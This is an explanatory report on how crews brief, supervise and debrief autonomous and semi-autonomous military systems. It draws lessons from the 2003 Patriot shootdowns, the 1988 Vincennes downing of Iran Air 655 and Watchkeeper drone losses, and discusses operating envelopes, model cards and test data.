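# How people brief, monitor and debrief autonomous military systems, and what they need to know about the outputs

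## What do operators of autonomous military systems do?

Autonomous military systems are machines and software that carry out part of a military task with little human input once switched on. Some fly or steer themselves. Others pick objects out of camera or radar data, and a smaller number can attack a target that no person individually chose. Armed forces use them as drones, as air and missile defences on ships and bases, and as software that sorts imagery and proposes targets. People remain responsible for all of them. Operators prepare the system for a mission, watch it while it runs if there is a working link, and afterwards work out what it did and why.

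The operator runs the platform or weapon. Much of the skill lies in judging how far to rely on what the system displays. How much of that judging happens during the mission depends mainly on who picks the target.

### Three classes of weapon

Most discussions borrow their vocabulary from a United States policy, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. The Department sorts weapons by what the human does, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is, as analysts explain in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress.

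A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. With the AIM-120, an air-to-air missile that American fighters carry, the pilot chooses an enemy aircraft and fires, and the missile's own radar seeker guides it through the last part of the flight. The US Department of Defense counts missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous when operators use tactics that make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. If the pilot fires at a bad moment, another aircraft may be in that view.

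An operator-supervised system picks its own targets, but its operator can step in and stop an engagement. The standard example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a Gatling gun that ships have carried since 1980 to defend against missiles and aircraft at close range. According to Michael Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a person normally controls the gun directly. When more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator switches on an automatic mode that engages them faster than a human could. Crews have relied on the Phalanx against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea.

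An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Operator-supervised systems are formally a subset of this class, so the Phalanx in automatic mode belongs to both. Israel's Harpy operates without such supervision. It circles over an area, homes in on radar transmissions and dives on the transmitter. Russia's V2U attack drone may be a newer example. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande call the V2U fully autonomous but also write that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, meaning a drone that plans its route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and chooses how to strike. These statements can both be true because the Department's test covers only selecting and engaging targets, and a drone could meet it while depending on people for much of the rest.

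The same drone running the same software can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on the operator's instruction. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a "specific target group", so a drone that an operator sends against that formation is semi-autonomous. A particular model of tank is not a specific target group, so a drone that an operator launches to attack any tank of that model inside a ten-kilometre square is autonomous.

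Many writers instead describe the human as "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones and "out of the loop" for the rest. Horowitz would drop this shorthand because it implies continuous human oversight, which even ordinary guided weapons lack once fired. He prefers to speak of human judgment over the use of force, which a commander can exercise before launch. The distinction matters to operators because a person can be "in the loop" while knowing very little about what the system is doing.

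The vocabulary is also unsettled. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap in Pentagon policy. Bondar and Mande want the definition to cover software that fuses sensor data and assigns targets, since that software can select the target while a drone only delivers the explosive. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. This report uses the 2023 definitions.

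### The operator and everyone else

The operator is rarely alone, and the other people involved each hold information that the operator needs.

The commander authorises the use of the weapon and answers for that decision. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), US policy expects someone to weigh up the conditions where the weapon will be used and choose to send it, after which it may run on its own. On a ship with a Phalanx, command authorises the use of the gun, while a sailor at the console makes the tactical choice to switch it to automatic. These decisions may be hours apart, and the sailor may see things that the commander could not have known.

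Analysts examine imagery and other intelligence to judge whether an object is what the software labels it and whether it is a legitimate target. Maintainers keep the aircraft, sensors and software working, so a maintainer may be the only person on the base who knows that a camera came back from repair yesterday. Developers build and test the system and, if it uses machine learning, choose its training examples. They have usually never met the crew.

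These are jobs rather than ranks, and units combine them as needed. Bondar and Mande describe a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with a first-person-view drone, a small craft flown through a video feed. A pilot flies the drone, another operator watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the payload, and a commander decides whether to strike. One drone hitting one target takes three to six people. Because the pilot does not make the decision to strike, the question "what did the operator know?" has at least three answers, depending on which person is meant.

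More autonomy shrinks this crew and moves the remaining human decisions earlier. Horowitz describes a future version of the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly with piloted fighters. A commander authorises them to attack enemy bombers on a given mission, and the jets then find the bombers and launch missiles with no operator involved. The commander is responsible, and what they know about the engagement beforehand comes only from testing, training and the plan.

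Official thinking in the United States is moving, although not consistently, toward having operators monitor actions that AI initiates. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV, quotes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026, including a passage envisioning "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". At present a human initiates the action. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. If practice follows the doctrine, operators will spend less time choosing actions and more time checking those the AI initiates.

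### The mission cycle

Military crews work in a cycle of planning, briefing, execution and debriefing. A simple case shows what passes between the stages. Suppose a small drone flies over a road, and its software draws a box around each vehicle in the video and labels it "military truck", "tank" or "civilian car". A human operator judges each box and passes on the ones that look right. (If the drone carried a missile and fired only at vehicles the operator picked, it would be a semi-autonomous weapon. Without a weapon it falls outside the US directive altogether, even if one of its boxes leads to an artillery strike ten minutes later.)

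In planning, the commander's staff set the area, the time window, the kinds of vehicle that matter and the rules of engagement, which govern when troops may use force. They also compare the expected conditions with the system's operating envelope, the conditions in which it has been tested and approved for use. If it was tested only by day and the mission is at dusk, planning is the best time to notice. The Department of Defense wants a weapon system to finish its engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of commanders and operators, and to stop or ask for input if it cannot, so somebody has to set those limits and enter them correctly.

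The crew receives the plan in a briefing, which should explain how the system is expected to behave in enough detail that they can notice when it behaves differently. For the drone over the road, the briefing should cover which vehicles it confuses, what it does when the radio link drops, who may call off the mission, and which labels the analyst wants to see before anyone acts.

During the mission, the crew compare the live picture with what they expected to see. They accept or reject target boxes, and they redirect the drone or bring it home when something looks wrong. When the crew use their judgment depends on the class of system. Drone crews judge each target, while Phalanx operators decide when to turn on the automatic mode and when to break off. With an autonomous weapon that no one can recall, the crew make their last useful judgment just before launch, because they can't correct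 a mistake in the plan or the briefing after that.

Execution should also leave a record of the video, the boxes the software drew, what the operator did with each box and when, and any loss of link. The crew uses this record in the debrief to reconstruct what happened and why it differed from the plan. Armies call a structured debrief of this kind an after-action review. Afterwards, planners may narrow the area for the next mission, instructors may change a lesson, maintainers get the fault reports, and developers get the images that the software mislabelled.

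The debrief has to cover more than malfunctions. The Department's definition of a failure also includes human error, faulty human-machine interaction, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. Bondar and Mande argue that as forces let an autonomous system do more, they need systematic post-mission analysis to learn how it behaves and where it fails. A crew that records the drone's mistakes as "operator rejected, no issue" loses that information.

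### Judging what the system shows

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer, set out this three-part definition in the 1980s and 1990s, largely with pilots in mind. At the first level, a drone operator sees six boxes on the road. At the second, the operator understands that the six vehicles are a convoy and that two of them have changed label twice in the last minute. At the third, the operator realises, while there is still time to act, that the convoy will reach a village in four minutes and that the drone will lose its link behind a ridge in three. Operators of autonomous systems also need to be aware of the machine itself, for instance which mode it is in.

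Legibility is how easily a trained person can tell from a system's outputs what it is doing, why, and how far to rely on it. It differs from transparency, which is the information the interface gives about the system's state, reasoning and expected results. A display that lists forty sensor values can be very transparent but hard to read in five seconds. Legibility also depends on the reader, so a force can improve it by training people as well as by changing the screen. Reading a system correctly is of limited use if the operator can't act on what they read. The White House memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action.

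All this should produce appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Each box on the operator's screen has four possible outcomes, since the box can be right or wrong and the operator can accept or reject it.

| | Operator accepts the label | Operator rejects the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Label is right** | A real military truck goes forward for a decision. | The crew loses a real target, or spends time checking it again. |
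| **Label is wrong** | A civilian car goes forward as a military truck. | The operator catches the mistake. |

Operators rely on a system appropriately when they accept its correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is dangerous, and operators do it partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing other evidence. Habitual distrust makes them reject correct outputs, which can also lead to deaths, for example if they dismiss a correct warning that a truck is carrying rockets.

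A single score for reliance can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose the software labels 100 vehicles as military trucks and 90 of the labels are right. One operator accepts every label, so judges 90 cases correctly. Another rejects 30 labels, of which 8 were wrong and 22 were right, and so judges 76 correctly. The first has the higher count but sent ten wrong vehicles forward, while the second sent two. The first operator's approach is probably fine if the next step is a closer look from another camera, but not if it is a missile. The second operator was also much better than chance at spotting errors, since rejecting 30 labels at random would have caught only about three of the ten. A confidence score beside each label could help operators decide which labels to doubt, provided it is well calibrated (labels marked 90% are right nine times in ten).

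The table leaves out two things. If the software doesn't box a vehicle, the operator has nothing to accept or reject, and will miss the vehicle if they look only at the boxes. And even a correct label identifies only what the object is. A military truck may be carrying prisoners or wounded soldiers, which is for the analyst and the commander to consider. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology makes the broader point in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that service members need to recognise when delegating a decision to a machine may be inappropriate, instead of defaulting to its judgment.

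All of this is harder when the software has learned its task from data. In rule-based automation, engineers write down the conditions, for example "alert if an object closes on the ship faster than a set speed". An operator can learn that rule, predict what will trigger it and guess how it might go wrong, such as by alerting on a fast friendly aircraft flying towards the ship. Complicated sets of rules still surprise people, but someone can trace the surprise to the rules that caused it. A learned model has no such list of rules. Training adjusts a very large number of internal values until the model labels its example images correctly, and it may end up relying on features a person would not use. If most of the tanks in the training images stood on grass, the model may be partly using the grass to identify them. It can then work very well for weeks and fail on the first day of snow, on vehicles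 the crew can easily recognise, so a run of good results is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. An update can also change which errors the model makes while the screen looks the same. This is one reason US policy, as the Congressional Research Service reads it, requires a weapon to be retested when machine learning changes its operating state.

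## What have accidents shown about operators who misread their systems?

The best-documented accidents involve older automation in which engineers wrote the rules, so investigators could compare what a system displayed with what its crew believed. Patriot crews in 2003 believed outputs that were wrong. In 1988, the consoles on USS Vincennes correctly showed an airliner climbing, but the crew told their captain it was descending. With the British Army's Watchkeeper drone, the problem was more that the software was too complex for the people flying it.

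### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot is a US Army air and missile defence system. Its radar follows objects in the sky, and its computer shows each one on the crew's screens as a symbol called a track. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve every shot. In automatic mode, Patriot fires at whatever meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, the engineering psychologist John Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where misidentification is much more likely.

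In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait. The second had just begun descending from about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry's findings. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

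The symbol was wrong because the criteria Patriot's computer used to recognise anti-radiation missiles were too broad. They were based partly on flight profile and covered the many types of missile available worldwide, so a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq.

The crew had little reason to doubt the symbol. The Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it drilled them on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. Knowing that would have given the crew a reason to wait, although waiting is hard when a missile might be a minute away.

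They were also short of information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. (The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was on its own. The term does not refer to the software.) Nobody had loaded the codes for the simple, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's encrypted IFF was working, but the Tornado's was not, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Tornado's crew had checked their switches and had no way of knowing that their aircraft was not identifying itself as friendly. The board listed eight contributory factors, one of which was firing doctrine and training.

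After this, commanders wanted a second check before Patriot fired again. According to Hawley, they had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that the software could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile, which was a false track produced by radar interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker, searching for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004) and died instantly.

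Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight, a judgment Hawley attributes to hindsight bias. The precaution had turned a preparatory order into a command to fire. Trust in the system explains this accident less well than it explains the Tornado shootdown, because the director was trying to hold back.

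The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot engaged all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas it was defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties during the same 30-day campaign. Suppose, for illustration, that the software misclassified one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile. About four friendly aircraft would then appear as missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the missile symbols would be wrong even though the software classified 99.99% of friendly sorties correctly. An operator who knew only the 99.99% figure would be far too confident that a missile symbol was a real missile.

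The panel identified three shortfalls. Encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Air defence units shared too little information, leaving some batteries "very much alone". Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software were better suited to a heavy missile attack than to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The panel recommended giving operators more control, which it said would require changes to software and displays as well as training.

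Hawley warned the Army about relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect. By his account, the Army came out of the 1991 Gulf War overconfident in Patriot and then reduced its crews' experience and training. The Army's own board later criticised that training for emphasising "rote drills" at the expense of critical thinking. Since 2003 instructors have used scenarios like the two shootdowns and shown trainees how to query the system to check its classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer, that soldiers still left the job before they became proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not go as planned.

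He has made this argument for decades, so he is not a neutral witness, but the British board reached much the same view of the training. He is also less optimistic about training than his criticisms might suggest. He no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for someone monitoring a nearly autonomous system, and he says it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably.

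### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar to computers, displays and missiles. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, used the system's tapes to reconstruct the seven-minute flight almost second by second.

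| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| **IFF reply** | Mode III, code 6760, as the control tower had assigned | Also Mode II, code 1100, which the ship associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| **Altitude** | A steady climb to 13,500 feet | Descending, at 7,800 feet |
| **Speed** | About 385 knots | 445 knots |

The Vincennes crew were under great pressure. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats, one of its two main guns had jammed, and a full-rudder turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment off the desks. Intelligence reports had warned of F-14s moving to Bandar Abbas, which is both a military and a civilian airfield, and of a possible attack around the Fourth of July weekend. The airliner took off 27 minutes late, flew towards the ship and did not answer radio warnings. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning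 of the possible threat.

The F-14 identification began with a real instrument reading. An operator checked the aircraft's IFF on a separate device that received signals from a range he set by hand. He had set it to the area around Bandar Abbas, and the setting did not follow the airliner as it moved. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so the device may well have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14, and a colleague typed that label onto the large shared display, where the whole command team could see one person's inference alongside the radar data.

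The altitude error is harder to explain. Each console could show the aircraft's altitude in a block of text, but the large displays could not show it in real time. In the last half-minute before the decision, the sailor coordinating tactical information reported that the aircraft was descending, eventually shouting. His own console would have shown a steady climb. The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed the report on without checking the readout in front of him. He told investigators he had reacted to people he knew and thought reliable. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person convinced that an attack is under way rejects data that do not fit.

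A reassigned track number may also have confused the crew. Vincennes first listed the airliner as track 4474, but the number soon changed to 4131. About two minutes before the launch, an operator called up 4474 for five seconds, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, speeds it never reached. The match may be a coincidence, and on its own it would not explain the reports of a descent.

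Some people read the situation correctly. One officer on Vincennes stood up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two sailors thought the aircraft was an airliner on a pilgrimage route, and their captain judged it no threat. A sailor on Vincennes had checked the airline schedule but missed the flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this to the dark room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure.

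The Navy had given the ship its top readiness rating, and in May, near the Philippines, the crew had practised telling attackers from ordinary air traffic. But they had deployed on short notice and skipped two exercises that ships bound for the Gulf normally completed. Their arrival briefing covered civilian air traffic in general terms, without specific routes or schedules. The captain had also moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, leaving the officer's old console to someone who had not finished qualifying for it. This removed a check on reports passed up the chain of command.

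Fogarty found no negligence. He concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. The senior officers who reviewed his report disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist thought it might have been pivotal and censured the air-defence adviser. Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the captain still faced an unidentified aircraft that was approaching his ship and ignoring warnings. Crowe's view prevailed, and the Secretary of Defense withdrew the censure.

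These reviewers were judging their own forces, and Crowe put the main responsibility on Iran. Even so, he recommended more work on the Aegis displays, including a way to show on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. His recommendation is hard to reconcile with the idea that the altitude mix-up made no difference.

### Watchkeeper

Watchkeeper is a surveillance drone that the British Army bought from the French company Thales. On 13 June 2018 one of them, WK050, landed beyond its planned touchdown point at Aberporth in west Wales and hit a tree near a school. Forces News reported in *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals* that five of the fleet of 54 had been wrecked. Aviation Safety Network's volunteer-written *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 212135* gives the phase of flight as "initial climb", which would fit a drone that touched down late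 and then lifted off again. If so, the crew would have needed to know very quickly whether it was landing or climbing away.

Another Watchkeeper had pitched into the ground in October 2014 because its software registered a landing while the drone was still on final approach, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*. A civilian crew was operating it.

The Watchkeeper drone WK043 crashed into Cardigan Bay on 24 March 2017, 20 minutes into a training flight by Royal Artillery pilots under instruction from Thales. The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) attributed the crash to computer failure, with inadequate training as a contributing factor, according to Morning Star's *IT glitch caused fourth army drone crash near Welsh village, report finds*. Janes quoted Lieutenant General Richard Felton,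 who used to run the authority, on the two Watchkeepers lost that year. He criticised Thales and the Ministry of Defence for not fully understanding how the drone works, making too little use of simulation and data, and giving those who fly it "a disproportionate level of complexity".

The Watchkeeper losses are therefore weaker evidence of operators misreading a system that worked properly. They suggest that if the manufacturer and the ministry don't fully understand a system, they can't teach a crew to read it.

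### Does training explain Patriot and Aegis?

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology use the Patriot and Vincennes cases to argue that organisations can instil automation bias in their crews. Patriot and Aegis, the combat system on the Vincennes, offer similar levels of automation. Operators of either can identify tracks by hand, let the software identify them, have it propose targets, or let it fire by itself. The difference, they argue, lay in how each service used its system. The Army made automatic engagement the default in a 2002 manual, taught rote drills and drew confidence from the Gulf War. The Navy involved several sailors in identifying each track and taught them that parts of Aegis could fail.

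The Army half of this argument is well supported, since the British board, the Defense Science Board and Hawley all say that the Army taught crews to trust Patriot. But Hawley accepts that ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an engagement, which was a reason for the automatic mode. Some of what looks like Army culture therefore came from the job Patriot had to do.

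Kahn and colleagues' evidence for what the Navy taught is much weaker. It is a training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes accident, so it can't show what that crew had learned and may reflect lessons from the accident. The passage they quote also isn't especially cautious. It warns that IFF equipment may malfunction, but tells crews who are short of time and have received no correct reply to assume that the contact is an enemy. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado reasoned in much the same way.

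They also write that Aegis identified the airliner as a civilian aircraft. But according to Crowe's review, Aegis was never meant to identify aircraft types, and people had to make that judgment. The system showed that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a Mode III code. The code was consistent with an airliner but didn't prove it was one, because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used the same mode.

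The inquiry's account of Vincennes fits poorly with Kahn and colleagues' treatment of it as a case of bias against the automation. The air-defence adviser missed the correct altitude on his console because he didn't look at it, not because he doubted it. In the same seven minutes, the crew readily believed a stray Mode II reading, which was wrong and also came from a machine.

*Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the Texas National Security Review, offers a rival explanation, that flaws in how the armed forces buy systems and develop software contributed to accidents including the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns. It also covers the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, in which ten sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software. Hawley makes the related complaint that the Pentagon leaves most serious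 evaluation until a design is nearly finished and too expensive to change.

Three shootdowns over 15 years, in very different conditions, can't show how much of the blame belongs to training and how much to design. Kahn and colleagues don't compare accident rates, and they accept that neither service's approach removes the risk. The record supports the narrower claim that Army training made Patriot crews more likely to accept a wrong classification, but it doesn't show that Navy training made Aegis crews sceptical, or that scepticism would have saved Flight 655.

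### How far the lessons carry over to learned models

Hawley expects developers of newer systems to say that the old experience no longer applies, and he thinks they are wrong. His case is strong on the human side. When real targets are rare and friends are many, a symbol marking a target is more likely to be wrong, whatever software draws it. Crews can also forget which mode a machine-learning system is in, or repeat a colleague's report without checking the screen, as easily as they could with older systems.

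His remedies apply less well to learned image classifiers. He wants crews to learn from experience with difficult cases when to trust a system and when to look harder. Patriot trainees can question a classification that rests on things such as speed, course and IFF, and the British board could trace the Tornado error to overly broad criteria and say how to fix them. These classifiers have no such criteria to check or tighten, and an update can make a crew's experience out of date.

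*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, goes further. It argues that brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to adversaries are design problems, not operator problems, and that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. It recommends that certification expose such weaknesses before the government awards a contract. The Tornado case partly supports this, since the criteria that led the system to classify the aircraft as a threat were in the computer before the crew started work. But the argument is too strong if it implies that little can change after fielding. Within two weeks of the Tornado shootdown, commanders had changed how Patriot batteries operated, which led to the death of the F/A-18's pilot. The Army later added checks on engagement decisions and changed its training.

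Learned models also make accidents harder to reconstruct. The Vincennes tapes were excellent, but analysts could not extract from them what the captain, his air-defence adviser and his tactical action officer had done at their own displays. With a learned model, investigators would need a record of the operators' actions, the exact images or signals the model received, and the version that was running.

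## What must operators be told before a mission?

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not know how loosely their computer defined an anti-radiation missile. The Vincennes crew had only a general briefing on civilian air traffic when they reached the Gulf. In both cases other people had the missing information, and a pre-mission briefing is the last routine chance to pass such information on. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a UK Ministry of Defence directive, requires whoever owns a risk to explain its uncertainties to everyone involved in operating the system.

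### What goes into a briefing

Operators must first be told the task and its limits on area, time and target type. Commanders tend to describe targets in military terms such as "enemy armour", while recognition software works from a fixed list of labels. The briefer has to explain which labels match the commander's terms and what the list leaves out. If the software has labels for trucks and tanks but none for ambulances, it may well label an ambulance as a truck. Limits are also easier to respect when operators know the reasons for them. A crew who know that a refugee convoy is due at 11:30 will act differently at 11:25 from a crew who know only that their time window is closing.

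The operating envelope needs two entries, one for the conditions the system can handle and one for those it will meet, because they may differ. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) explains that engineers of automated vehicles call these the "operational design domain" and the "target operational domain". Listing them side by side makes a mismatch easy to spot. The same paper describes an envelope for ships that includes the human operators' abilities and the fallbacks available to them. By that standard, a drone that is safe with two experienced operators could be outside its envelope with a single tired operator.

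Crews also need to know whether conditions missing from the envelope are allowed. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes a standard for automated driving in which an envelope can be restrictive, excluding anything not listed, or permissive, allowing anything not listed. If a drone's entry reads "desert, daylight; avoid heavy rain", snow is outside the envelope on the restrictive reading and inside it on the permissive one. Crews should assume the restrictive reading unless told otherwise.

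The system's envelope also includes its role. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests that testers define a bounded mission for each AI agent and tie their confidence in it to a specific role, such as advising or planning. Good results in an advisory role are weak evidence that an agent will plan well.

Crews may be tempted to use a system slightly outside its operating envelope, which is riskier with learned models than with most equipment. The office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering points out that small changes in input can produce chaotic changes in a machine-learning system's output. Without a theory of how the system behaves, testers have little basis for estimating its performance between or beyond the points they tested.

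Operators next need to know the system's known failure modes. An overall accuracy figure is a poor substitute because operators can't tell from it what to watch for. A useful briefing describes what triggers each error, what it looks like on the screen and what to do about it. For example, Maven is the Pentagon's project to apply AI to drone video and, later, satellite images. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book about the project, told The Wire China that in Ukraine the algorithms could not pick out tanks with their turrets blown off, so they were no use for assessing damage. A crew could therefore be told not to use the tank label to judge whether a strike worked.

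Operators need to know how many seconds without a signal count as a lost link, what the system does next, and whether it can still attack. A drone might circle, land, fly home or carry on with its task, and any of these could be disastrous on some missions. For example, the shortest way home may pass over a friendly air-defence battery whose crew isn't expecting it. Operators also need to know what their screen will show, because a frozen picture of an empty road can look like a live one.

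Briefers should tell operators about every software change since their last flight, including improvements. If developers retrain a model on winter images and it begins to recognise trucks in snow, operators who spent a month learning to ignore its winter labels will keep rejecting correct ones until someone tells them about the change. The briefing should include the version number, what changed and which tests the developers repeated.

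Procedures for stopping a system need exact wording. In 2003, an order to bring Patriot launchers to "ready" set off a launch, and "stop" can be just as ambiguous. It may mean hold position, come home, cease attacking or cut the engine, and it may have no effect on a missile already in flight. Operators need to know what each command does, how long it takes, and the point after which it no longer works.

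Finally, the briefer should name who may launch, enlarge the area, add a target type, switch on an automatic mode, approve a target and call a halt. It makes sense to let only a few people widen what the system may do, but to let nearly everyone stop it. This will cause some needless halts, which matter more for a battery under missile attack than for a surveillance drone.

### Where the information comes from

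Briefers take most of this information from documents, some of which national rules require. The documents' names and authors vary between programmes, but they usually look something like this.

| Document and usual author | Contents | What an operator needs | What a commander needs | What a tester needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator manual** (manufacturer, armed force) | Controls, modes, warnings, emergency steps | What each mode does and how to stop it | When it is too late to stop | Intended behaviour, to compare with actual behaviour |
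| **Model card** (developers) | Purpose, test scores, known limits | Which labels to doubt | Whether the developers intended this use | The version and the data behind each score |
| **Data documentation** (developers) | Origin and content of the training data, known gaps | Which places, seasons and vehicles the data cover | Whether the enemy's equipment is included | Full sources, so that test images don't repeat training images |
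| **Test summary** (testers) | Results under each condition | Conditions with poor results | Error rates in conditions like the mission's | Methods and raw results |
| **Change notice** (developers, programme office) | New version, changes, repeated tests | What will look or behave differently | Whether the system's approval still applies | Exact changes, to decide what to retest |

Model cards are already common in the AI industry. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025), a study of published cards, found that almost all of them stated the model's intended use, but fewer covered its limitations or inappropriate uses. None covered how users could interpret the model's predictions. Operators most need to know the limitations. The study was not about military systems, whose cards may be better.

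A model card also leaves out the equipment around the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) argues for a broader "system card" because risk arises from the whole chain of data, model and product. For example, Manson reports that on a drone boat with only one camera, a drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking, which nobody could learn from a description of the model alone. *Policy Cards* (2025) points out that none of these cards sets binding rules for use, so someone on the commander's staff still has to turn "evaluated on desert imagery" into "do not rely on labels over snow".

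Test scores depend heavily on which images produced them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled systems, separates four sets of data. Developers train the model on one set and tune it on another from the same population. They share a test set with the testers, which may also come from that population. The testers keep an independent set to themselves, and it includes examples unlike those in the training data. A model trained on desert images could therefore score 95% on the shared set and do badly on the independent one, so an operator who hears "95%" should ask which set produced it. (The manual, as issued in December 2024, does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning.)

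It also helps to tell operators how well humans do the same task. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that in tests Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. A commander who saw only the 60% figure could not tell whether the software was weak or the objects were hard for anyone to identify.

### Secret, thin and outdated documents

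Much of this information belongs to companies that would rather not share it. In 2023 the US Army suggested requiring contractors to provide an "AI bill of materials" outlining how they trained their AI and what vulnerabilities it might have. Companies objected that this would expose their intellectual property, and by April 2024 the Army was planning a short summary card instead. C4ISRNET's *Army may swap AI bill of materials for simpler baseball cards* (2024) reports that Young Bang, a senior Army acquisition official, compared it to a baseball card, with some statistics about the algorithm and its intended use. According to Breaking Defense, Bang said the Army had wanted the fuller document to understand security risks and did not intend to reverse-engineer anyone's product.

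A good summary card might be enough for an operator. Testers need more detail, because a card with an overall score and the description "recognises vehicles from the air" can omit that every vehicle in the training images stood on sand. Adding a line on the places and seasons in those images would supply much of the missing information and reveal little about how the algorithm works.

Bang also expected the Army to retrain some commercial models on sensitive or classified data. The company's card would then describe the model as it was before retraining, and the drone crew might not have clearance to read the record of what changed. But crews rarely need the underlying data, and a warning such as "Do not rely on labels over snow" can often be classified at a lower level than the test that prompted it.

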